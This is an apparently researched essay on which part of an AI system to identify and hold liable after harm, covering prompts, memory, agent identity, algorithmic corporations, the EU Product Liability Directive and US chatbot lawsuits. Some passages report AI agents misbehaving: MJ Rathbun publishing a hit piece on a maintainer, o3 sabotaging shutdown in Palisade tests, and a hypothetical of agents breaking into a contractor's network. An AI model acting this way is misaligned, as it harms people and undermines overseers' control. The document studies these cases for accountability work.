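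The main source is Shambaugh's own blog, in particular The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which quotes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator described setting up an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. (One line of the statement actually reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.)

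The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The public accounts don't establish which model wrote the post, so anyone filing a report that required naming the weights would have to leave that field blank.

At least one version of the personality file is public. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with a rule against being an "asshole". It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. Its last line invited the agent to keep updating the file.

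Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI. Part of the evidence for autonomy is the account's activity log. The Shamblog used it to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. The log is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it can't rule out a short message from the operator at the start.

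If the agent did act on its own, it matters who wrote the file. Shambaugh sees signs that both the operator and the agent did, since some misspelled lines look human and others read like an AI's. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. If the operator wrote them, the attack looks like the result of a careless setup. If the agent added them, perhaps after its time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the fault lies more in letting it rewrite its own instructions unsupervised.

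Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which could have settled how the text came to be written. The operator supplied only a single copy. The agent had also published a copy, which matched the operator's except that it lacked the last few lines. The match makes the text more credible but doesn't show how it was written.

### The five questions

| Question | System prompt | Scaffolding and tools | Memory |
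|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider identify it? | Only if the operator publishes it, and the published copy may differ from the one in use | Rarely, unless the code is open source | The user may see some saved notes; nobody else outside the firm can |
| Does it stay the same? | No, but every version is cheap to keep | It changes with each release, and outside tools can change without notice | It changes every session, and an agent may overwrite it |
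| Does changing it change the behaviour? | Yes, and an investigator can test it line by line | Yes, but recreating a tool's past failure is difficult | Yes, if somebody kept a copy from before the harm |
| Can someone fix it? | C, in minutes | B, in its next release; a supplier, for its own tool | C or the customer, once they know which note is wrong |
| Is there a party able to pay? | C, or A if the fault is in a hidden prompt | B or the tool's supplier | C stores it, but a customer, the agent or a stranger may have written it |

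### Too short-lived and too private?

One objection to all three layers is that they don't last and outsiders can't see them. The July instructions were live for 16 hours and never appeared in the public repository. MJ Rathbun's file could change whenever the agent ran. Memory also contains personal information, such as people's illnesses in a pharmacy, so it can't be published.

The first half of the objection is about record-keeping. A 2,000-word prompt takes up about 12 kilobytes, so a thousand versions would fit in about 12 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each. If C saved each version of its prompt and logged the version's hash with every reply, an investigator could recover the exact prompt behind any reply. The log would have to cover the complete input that reached the model, since a hash of xAI's official prompt would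 have missed the instructions its code added in July.

Privacy is a harder problem, but an operator can preserve evidence without publishing it. Pustozerova and colleagues separate what a firm should log from what a report should disclose, but leave open what belongs in each. An incident report could give the date of a saved note and the kind of author who wrote it, while C keeps the note itself for an investigator or a court to examine.

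The main argument for naming these layers is that someone can fix them quickly, whereas A might need months to retrain its model. This gives a regulator trying to stop further overdoses a strong reason to want the prompt in the report, even if the weights also contributed.

But a quick fix can destroy evidence, because when C deletes the faulty line, it also deletes the configuration that an injured customer would need to reproduce. xAI removed the old code in July and rebuilt the system around it, so an outsider testing Bicking's theory would have needed the company to supply both the instructions and the model. Saving a copy first would take C almost no effort, but C may have little incentive to do so because the copy might incriminate it.

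## The individual AI agent as the unit

It is natural to say that MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh. The name refers to an agent that seemed to last through any changes to its weights or prompt, rather than to a particular set of weights or a fixed prompt. If the law recognised such agents, an incident report could name one and a court might even penalise it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will need to do this, and distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI agent to a human principal, the person or firm it acts for. Thick identity singles out the agents themselves, as lasting units that have coherent goals and that the law could sanction directly. When the pharmacy assistant recommends an overdose, thin identity lets the customer trace the recommendation to C. Thick identity would show whether the agent that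 made the mistake also advised the next customer.

Even thin identity can be difficult to establish, because anyone who might be liable has a reason to hide, and starting another AI instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

### The case for penalising agents

The argument for thick identity has five steps:

1. AI agents make decisions and pursue goals that no human chose in detail.
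2. The people behind them can't prevent every harm at a reasonable cost, so holding only those people liable will leave much of it undeterred.
3. A competent agent changes its behaviour when a penalty would obstruct its goals.
4. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals that led to the harm.
5. The law must therefore divide AI systems into units that match their goals.

Arbel and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that a system's behaviour tends to bring about some result, so the argument doesn't depend on consciousness. With that definition, the first step is fairly safe. For example, an agent that plans a poetry reading picks a venue and a guest list that its user never considered. But its goals come from its training, the system prompt, the user's request and whatever it encounters during the task. Three lines of old instructions were enough to change Grok's behaviour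 overnight, so an agent's goals may not last long enough to identify it.

For the second step, they compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart may have been unable to foresee the crime, but the employee could have prevented it by not doing it. The law therefore needs the option of punishing the employee as well as the company.

The third step has the weakest evidence. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal consequences and watch language models adjust. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy.

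These results show that models respond to information about consequences in their prompts. But a court judgment usually comes long after the instance that did the harm has finished, so a fine can affect later behaviour only if somebody retrains the model or if later instances learn of the fine through a prompt, a saved memory or a search. An agent might also know from its training that certain acts carry penalties. The premise is plausible for an agent that knows the penalty in advance and plans far enough ahead for it to matter, but the argument depends on a broader claim.

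The fourth step rests on an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty continues to misbehave. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, but their bodies don't show which case applies.

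### Counting the agents in one home

The main example in *How to Count AIs* takes place in 2030. Anthropic's Claude offers to improve a user's slow internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service based on OpenAI's GPT-7. A group of small open-source Qwen agents probes nearby routers, and Amazon's Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with the rest.

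Three months later, the FBI visits the home because it has been using a defence contractor's network. One or more of the agents had got in by trying default passwords. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an AI mapping service, and something calling itself a particular build of Claude had approved the connection. Nobody admits to running that build, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

If each running copy counts as an agent, there are 18 Claudes, including the original, plus all the other AIs. If each model counts as one agent, the Claudes are a single agent, which may also include Alexa, since Amazon already runs Alexa on a customised Claude. If agents are counted by goal, the whole group could be a single agent that aims to speed up the internet. But in one version of the story, a stranger has set GPT-7 to hijack home networks, and an innocent Claude falls into the trap. The same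 logs would then contain at least two agents with opposed goals.

Each way of counting gives odd results somewhere:

| Two actions belong to one agent if they share | Someone copies the agent | Agents combine | Someone shuts it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing new exists, so every customer's assistant is one agent | Claude and Qwen remain separate however closely they cooperate | Ending a conversation has no effect, and the agent survives as a file that nobody runs |
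| An instance | Each copy is a new agent with a clean record | Each did a fragment of the work, perhaps a harmless one | It disappears when its task ends, usually before anyone complains |
| A conversation | Both branches have the same past and an equal claim to be the original | Two companies' models that take turns in one chat are one agent | Anyone with the saved text can resume it a year later |
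| A persona | Anyone who copies the personality file has the same agent, on any model | One chat that plays several characters contains several agents | Someone could train another model on its old conversations and bring it back |
| Goals | The copies are one agent, unless each aims to do the job itself | Strangers' agents become one if their goals happen to match | It survives as long as anything else pursues the goal |

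Counting agents by weights also requires deciding whether B's fine-tune is still A's model. If it is, B's clinical assistant is the same agent as A's general chatbot.

The best rule for counting agents depends on the purpose of the count. Suppose C has a second copy of the model check every dose before the customer sees it. If we count by instances, C has an independent checker. Counting by weights is more useful here because it treats the two copies as one agent checking its own work, and both copies may miss the same errors.

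Penalties require the last rule, and outsiders can't easily apply it. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Either booking might satisfy both copies, or each might try to get its own destination. A developer's training records would provide some evidence, since two models rewarded for a joint result may act as a unit even if their weights differ, but a court would seldom have those records.

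### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, instead of choosing a rule for what counts as one agent. Humans would own the company and AI agents would run it. The law would recognise the company, and the agents would organise themselves within it.

An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their identity, and a sale would take effect only once it was on a public record. One agent would start with the company's private key, a secret code for producing digital signatures that others can check but can't forge. That agent could then issue tokens that grant narrower powers. One token might let a copy of Claude inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might let a second copy spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each signature against a national register.

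Any action with a valid signature would legally be the company's own. The company couldn't argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because sub-agents would have no separate legal status. Arbel and colleagues expect that registration will eventually have to be compulsory for agents that act in public, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, has no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand.

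This would help a lot in establishing thin identity wherever somebody checks signatures. But the contractor's router required only a password, so the break-in would have left no certificate. Signatures also can't show why an agent acted. If an agent issued a harmful order because it had read a poisoned document, its signature would still be valid.

The claim about thick identity is more ambitious. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. The agent with the main key would therefore share broad powers only with agents whose goals it trusted, and would give the rest small, temporary permissions. For example, Istanbul-Claude might let Copenhagen-Claude research taxis to the airport and nothing else. A-corps whose key-holders trusted the wrong agents would waste their assets on conflicting projects and fail. Arbel and colleagues predict that each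 surviving A-corp would eventually behave as one coherent agent, without anyone having to discover its members' goals.

There are several reasons for doubt. An instance that exists for twenty minutes has little stake in the company's future unless its goals extend beyond its own task. Arbel and colleagues also concede in a footnote that an owner might pay out all the assets and close the company, though they think the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its agents spend some of the profits on their own goals. And because bankruptcy eliminates companies that lose money, it may eliminate careful companies and spare companies whose victims never sue.

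Copies of the same model in different A-corps are a more serious problem. Thousands of unrelated A-corps would presumably run on the same few models. If copies of a model care only that some copy succeeds, seizing one A-corp's assets may not deter them, because copies in other A-corps can still succeed. Arbel and colleagues say that their scheme works whether or not models care about their copies, provided the copies are within the same A-corp, but nothing keeps them there. Registration fees may discourage one owner from creating many A-corps, but they won't stop separate owners from choosing the same model.

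### Persons, owners and thin capital

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) also reports that critics think the threat of prosecution means little to an algorithm. Arbel and colleagues reply that companies have no feelings either, and the law has treated them as persons for centuries because doing so is useful.

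*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) proposes another option, short of personhood, in which agents have legal duties but no rights. One reason is that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work only if the employee has broken a legal duty, and an agent with no duties can't break one. The proposal would still need a way to count agents, and it leaves courts and legislatures to decide when several copies are one actor.

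A more practical worry is that owners could avoid liability through companies with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they invested. For example, an A-corp with $20,000 could save $5,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 1% chance of injuring somebody at a cost of $1 million.

- Expected harm to others: 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000
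- Expected loss to the A-corp: 1% × $20,000 = $200

A company able to pay in full would reject the shortcut. The A-corp would take it, and the injured person would get at most $20,000. Ignoring any future profits at stake, the A-corp would need $500,000 in assets before the risk outweighed the saving. A perfectly rational agent makes this problem worse because it will correctly calculate that the shortcut is worth taking.

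Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay when they have underfunded a company, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Owners who order a wrong or act negligently are also personally liable. If that is not enough, legislators could remove the limit on owners' liability altogether. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would be more direct, since an injured stranger would not also have to show that the owner is liable.

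The remaining objection is that holding human principals liable is enough. The legal scholar Jack Balkin holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply that liability gives people no reason to take care when they couldn't have prevented the harm. But a firm that must pay for every harm can use fewer agents, buy a better model or keep agents away from dangerous work, even if it can't foresee any particular mistake. An A-corp's money also comes from its owner or ultimately belongs to its owner, so fining the agent largely amounts to fining the owner up to a limit. The Walmart employee, by contrast, has their own savings and liberty to lose.

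The A-corp has a clearer advantage when the owner is abroad, dead or bankrupt, because a court can still seize any real assets the company holds.

### Argentina's bill

In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, submitted a bill for a new category of AI-operated companies, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reported. The bill would replace a 1972 companies law. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a company could operate through AI agents without employees if its name included the word "Automated".

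The bill requires more human involvement than its publicity suggests. The Next Web reports that even the bill's most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, but that may not help someone the company injures years later.

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues welcome the idea of holding an automated company liable, with its assets, for harm its agents cause. But they object that the bill has no register of keys and no disclosure of the ultimate owners, so a victim may never learn which company's agent was responsible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes the plan more broadly, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems.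 Milei replied that a defined legal category would give regulators a named structure to hold responsible.

The minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The debate then stalled until a committee resumed it on 11 August, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026). In early October, *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) still described the proposal as a bill. An apparently separate text in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados), also covers automated companies, and its summary lists human responsibility and the identification of the companies' real owners.

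### The five questions

| Question | An agent without a company | An agent inside an A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider identify it? | By its account name at best, which another agent can imitate | Yes, if it signed the action and the outsider checked |
| Does it stay the same? | Only under some ways of counting | The company does, even if its owner replaces every model in it |
| Does changing it change the behaviour? | Replacing the whole agent may, without showing which part was at fault | Not necessarily, because a new company can run the same agent |
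| Can someone fix it? | Its operator can stop it or edit its files | The owner can also revoke a token, which stops one sub-agent and leaves the rest working |
| Is there a party able to pay? | Not the agent, which owns nothing | Yes, up to the company's assets, and sometimes the owner's |

### Failures between agents

An agent may also call on other firms' agents to complete a task. Suppose C's assistant, built by B, must calculate a child's dose. While handling the request, it selects a records agent from firm D and a dosing agent from firm E. D's agent returns the child's weight in pounds, as the number 44, but E's agent takes weights in kilograms. Both firms document the units their agents use. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, the child should get about 200 milligrams but gets 440.

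No human chose this combination of agents, and each agent did what its maker had designed it to do. D's agent and E's agent would each pass any test run on that agent alone. Changing any one of the three agents could have prevented the overdose, so an investigator who replaces them one at a time will find three causes.

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan explains why existing rules fit such cases badly. The law on component parts assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. The rule on employers requires a principal who authorised the act, and C may not know that D's agent was involved. A court can divide blame among several wrongdoers only if it can see what each contributed, which agents' records rarely show. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred firms that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm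 on its own, but it doesn't specify how three such firms should divide liability.

A-corps would help the family find the defendants, since three companies would have signed three valid messages, but the signatures wouldn't determine how to divide the blame. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise. In this case that would be B, which had the best chance to check the units. The presumption would give the family one firm to sue first, though it could be harsh on a small developer whose agent relied on a larger firm's false answer.

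Srinivasan would also require a record of every handoff, listing each agent's instructions, output and developer, and a standard way to identify agents across firms. In the overdose case, the handoff matters most because D's agent holds a correct weight and E's agent did its arithmetic correctly. The error becomes visible only when somebody sees that the number 44 passed from one to the other without a unit.

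## Products and components in liability law

The family in that last case could sue three firms but can't identify which part was faulty. Product liability law helps people in roughly that position because it starts with the finished product. If that product was defective and injured someone, its manufacturer has to pay. Whether the fault lay in the weights, the prompt or a database is mostly a matter for the manufacturer to settle with its suppliers.

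The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and was written with software in mind. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. The text EU legislators adopted, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles. Almost all its references to AI are in the recitals, which carry less weight than the articles.

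### The directive's terms

- A **product** is any movable thing, and the definition expressly includes software. According to the recitals, it makes no difference whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers.
- A **component** is any item, tangible or intangible, that someone has built into a product or connected to it.
- A **related service** is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. It counts as a component.
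- A **manufacturer** is anyone who develops or makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. A firm that develops a product for its own use also qualifies.
- **Manufacturer's control** covers more than possession. A manufacturer has control when it carries out, authorises or consents to the addition of a component, an update or a modification. It also has control as long as it is able to supply updates.
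- A **substantial modification** is a change after release that counts as substantial under product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must pass two tests. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a hazard, change one or raise the level of risk.

None of these definitions mentions weights. The recitals list AI systems as software but exclude "information", including the content of digital files and mere source code. A file of weights that nobody is running might therefore be excluded as information. This matters little once B has built the model into a product, because a component can be "any item".

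### Who is liable for the overdose

Suppose the pharmacy assistant goes on sale in January 2027 and all three firms act commercially in the EU. B is the easiest to classify. It develops the clinical assistant, so it is a manufacturer, and it is liable for every component that it built in or agreed to. B remains liable even if nobody can establish which base model the assistant contained.

A is liable alongside B if A's model was defective, B integrated it into the assistant, and it made the assistant defective. The outdated dosing table is the obvious example. But A can reply that a general-purpose model is not defective just because it sometimes gets a dose wrong. Courts judge defectiveness by the safety that the public at large may expect, given the product's reasonably foreseeable use. A would point to its terms of use, which might rule out medical advice. That may not be enough, because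 under the recitals a warning doesn't cure an otherwise defective product, and A can hardly call medical questions unforeseeable if it sells its model to health-software firms.

C's position depends heavily on branding. If the assistant appears on C's website as C's own product, C has presented itself as the manufacturer and is liable as one. If it carries B's brand, C is probably a distributor. The customer can then ask C to name a liable firm established in the EU, or C's own supplier, and C becomes liable only if it fails to do so within a month. (If B is outside the EU and C brought the product into the EU market, C may be an importer, whose liability matches a manufacturer's.)

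C can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the product outside B's control. Adding an instruction to keep replies short probably isn't a substantial modification, because B sells a product with a space for the customer's prompt and should have foreseen such instructions. It would be different if B had sold an assistant for questions about opening hours and C had turned it into one that recommends doses. The Commission's one-third compute threshold for fine-tuned models is not part of this test.

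| Where the fault lay | A | B | C, using B's brand | C, using its own brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's outdated dosing table | Liable if the model itself was defective | Liable | Not liable if it names B in time | Liable |
| B's fine-tune or code | Can blame B's design | Liable | Not liable if it names B in time | Liable |
| C's prompt, memory or database | Not liable | Probably liable if it agreed to the addition | Liable if the addition was a substantial modification | Liable |

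The third row shows how far B's responsibility may reach. Control includes consent, so a supplier that invites its customers to add prompts and databases may have consented to what they add. Under the recitals, however, merely making a connection technically possible, or failing to forbid it, is not consent. A list of approved databases would look much more like consent than an open port would.

Article 11(1)(f) gives the maker of a defective component two defences. It is not liable if it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. A could use the first defence if B's code had dropped the units. It might use the second if B had sent clinical data for A to train on, although it is unclear whether a dataset counts as an instruction. Either way, the customer can still sue B, so the difficulty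 of deciding who modified a hosted model mainly affects the firms.

Under Article 11(1)(g), a firm that became a manufacturer only by modifying someone else's product escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. C could try to show this by running the assistant with and without its prompt and getting the same overdose both times. A firm that had fine-tuned all the weights would struggle to prove it, since training on one subject can change answers on others. The defence does not cover a firm that put its own name on the product, so C could still have to pay because its logo was at the top of the page, even if it proved that its prompt did not affect the faulty part.

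The overdose that arose between three firms' agents fits these rules less well. B's assistant chose D's and E's agents while it was running, and B may never have consented to either. D's and E's agents would then be separate products, and the family would have to show that a particular product was defective. Their best argument is probably against B, because courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products on the one in question, and an assistant that accepts a child's weight without a unit is arguably unsafe wherever the number comes from.

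### Joint liability and recourse

When several firms are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the customer can claim the full amount from any of them. The firm that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law (recourse).

Suppose a court awards the customer €300,000. The assistant carries C's brand, and national law assigns 20% of the responsibility to A, 50% to B and 30% to C. The customer collects the full amount from C, which can then claim €60,000 from A and €150,000 from B. If B is bankrupt, C recovers only A's share and bears €240,000 of the award, unless national law divides B's share between A and C. If each firm were liable only for its own share, the customer would lose B's €150,000 instead.

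This makes it much less necessary to identify the right unit before compensating anyone. The customer needs to show that the product was defective and find one solvent manufacturer. The firms can argue about weights and prompts later, when they seek recourse from each other, and they at least hold the records and can afford experts.

Contracts matter only at that later stage. Article 15 prevents a firm from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract. Between firms, Article 12(2) expressly protects a small software maker if the manufacturer using its component has agreed not to seek recourse. If B were small enough and C had signed such a waiver, C would bear B's share even if B could afford to pay it. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left out the Article 12(2) rule. The German government considered it unnecessary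 because ordinary contract law already covered it.

### Products that change after release

The old law suited products such as kettles, which leave the factory in a fixed state. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. But Article 11(2) withdraws this defence if the cause was software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. So B could not defend itself by showing that the assistant gave correct doses in January and that an update broke it in March.

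Two of the circumstances that courts weigh in deciding whether a product is defective also concern change. The first, in Article 7(2)(c), is the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The wording seems broad enough to include an agent that rewrites its own memory file but whose weights never change. The second, in Article 7(2)(e), is the date at which courts judge the product's safety. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, that date is when the product leaves its control, which for a hosted assistant may not happen until B shuts the service down.

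A large enough change to a product legally creates a new one. Under the recitals, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can be such a change, and the modified product counts as released on the day it changed. Claims normally expire ten years after release, so a substantial modification restarts that period. It could also bring an assistant first sold in 2025 under the new directive. Smaller updates have neither effect, so both sides have a reason to dispute how much an update changed the product.

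Continuing control also weakens the development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Before 2025, a firm whose narrow fine-tune had become broadly misaligned might have had a good case, but its case would be poor now that Betley and colleagues' results are public. According to the recitals, the relevant period is the whole time the product is within the manufacturer's control, so B has to keep up with new research for as long as it runs the assistant.

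### Proving a defect from outside

The customer still has to prove the defect and its link to the injury, and at first has only a conversation and a hospital record.

Under Article 9, once the customer has made the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. This can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose, so C might have to produce its prompt history in a form that a judge can follow. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

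Article 10 provides several other presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a failure to build in logging that the law requires.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes. A dose a thousand times too high, because the code turned micrograms into milligrams, might qualify, but a dose that is wrong only for someone with a kidney condition probably would not.
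- It presumes the causal link once the customer has proved a defect that typically causes this kind of damage.
- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the customer need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals specify that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that the difficulty exists.

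These rules help a customer most against B, or against C if C has put its name on the assistant. A pharmacy assistant that recommends a dangerous dose is very likely a defective product, whichever layer was responsible. To hold A liable as well, the customer has to show that the base model was defective, which requires knowing more about the cause. A customer who can't tell which part failed is therefore better off suing the firm that assembled the parts.

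Under the recitals, a court may also find a product defective, without examining it, because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This idea may suit software better than the bottles and pacemakers it came from, because every copy of B's release 4.2 is identical when it leaves B. A customer of another pharmacy chain could argue that one judgment against release 4.2 is enough to prove every copy defective, and B would answer that each chain's prompt makes a different product.

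The disclosure rule is weak when evidence no longer exists, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal and the directive contains no general duty to save every version of a prompt or memory. Courts will have to settle whether C "fails to disclose" a file that it overwrote months before the lawsuit.

### What the directive leaves out

Compensation covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only natural persons can claim, so C could not use the directive to recover the business it lost after the overdose. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that, even though it makes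 a firm that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries the agent causes.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If A were a university lab that published its weights for free, the customer could not sue A, but could still sue B for building a defective model into a commercial product. The exemption does not apply to software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Scott Shambaugh could not recover damages under the directive for the attack on his reputation, because reputational harm is not a listed kind of damage. An anonymous hobbyist's agent also may not be a commercial product.

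National law still governs claims for carelessness. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided over reviving the idea.

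A directive also needs national legislation before people can rely on it in an ordinary lawsuit. The latest full count, in the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dates from less than four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026. Three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had passed their laws, and twelve more had drafts. The number of states with laws has probably risen since, because the German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). But five days before the deadline, the Austrian government still had not submitted a bill to parliament, as Januschewsky complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

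The national versions will differ in minor ways. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to benefit from that presumption.

### Garcia and the Character.AI app

The United States has no equivalent statute. Product liability is mainly state law that judges have developed case by case, and it has traditionally covered tangible objects. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, excludes services but counts other things as products when people distribute and use them much as they do tangible objects.

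*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to invented personas on the Character.AI app. Garcia's complaint named the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on language models.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages. The unit was therefore the app and its features, not the words of any particular conversation.

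Google stayed in the case as an alleged component manufacturer because Garcia claimed that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Its position resembles A's under the EU directive, but the EU rule requires a defective component, while American law can also hold a component maker liable for helping to integrate a sound component in a way that makes the product dangerous. In Florida, A would take on more risk by sending engineers to help B build the clinical assistant than by only selling access to its model.

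Conway decided only that the claims could proceed, assuming Garcia's allegations were true. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury considered whether the app was defective. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Raine and the ChatGPT cases

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, are suing in California. Their *First Amended Complaint* begins with strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, then repeats both as negligence claims. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unidentified employees and investors.

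In the complaint, as quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the family attributes the death to "deliberate design choices". These include a memory that collected personal details across conversations, and a human-like style with first-person pronouns and a reassuring tone. The family treats memory as a feature that OpenAI designed, so they don't have to prove that any one saved note was false or harmful.

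A related complaint shows how easily the unit can shift. Tech Justice Law (2025), which represents another ChatGPT user, Jacob Irwin, describes the OpenAI company that runs the business as responsible for "the specific defective product at issue, ChatGPT-4o". In the next paragraph, it alleges that a second OpenAI company owns "the defective GPT-4o model at issue". The first phrase describes a consumer service with a prompt, a memory and an interface, and the second describes the model inside it. A lawyer loses nothing by naming both while OpenAI owns both, but in the pharmacy case the two phrases would refer to different firms' products.

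In February 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* gives the proceeding's official title as "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT with GPT-4o is a product at all. One law firm's summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, lists that question among the central issues. In late May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still described the proceeding as one that would rewrite the law.

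### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal right to sue over them.

Under the bill, developers would face claims for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer, the bill's word for an operator, would be liable in the same way as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended purpose.

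The bill is more lenient toward C than the EU directive is. A pharmacy that put its own name on B's assistant without changing it would be a manufacturer in the EU, but under the bill it would have neither modified nor misused the product. The bill makes more sense if the aim is to put pressure on whoever can fix the product, while the EU rule is more useful to a customer who has seen only one company name. The bill also gives developers and deployers a reason to argue over whether each prompt is a substantial modification. A developer would say that "keep replies short" is one, and C would say it is ordinary use.

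### Is a hosted service a product?

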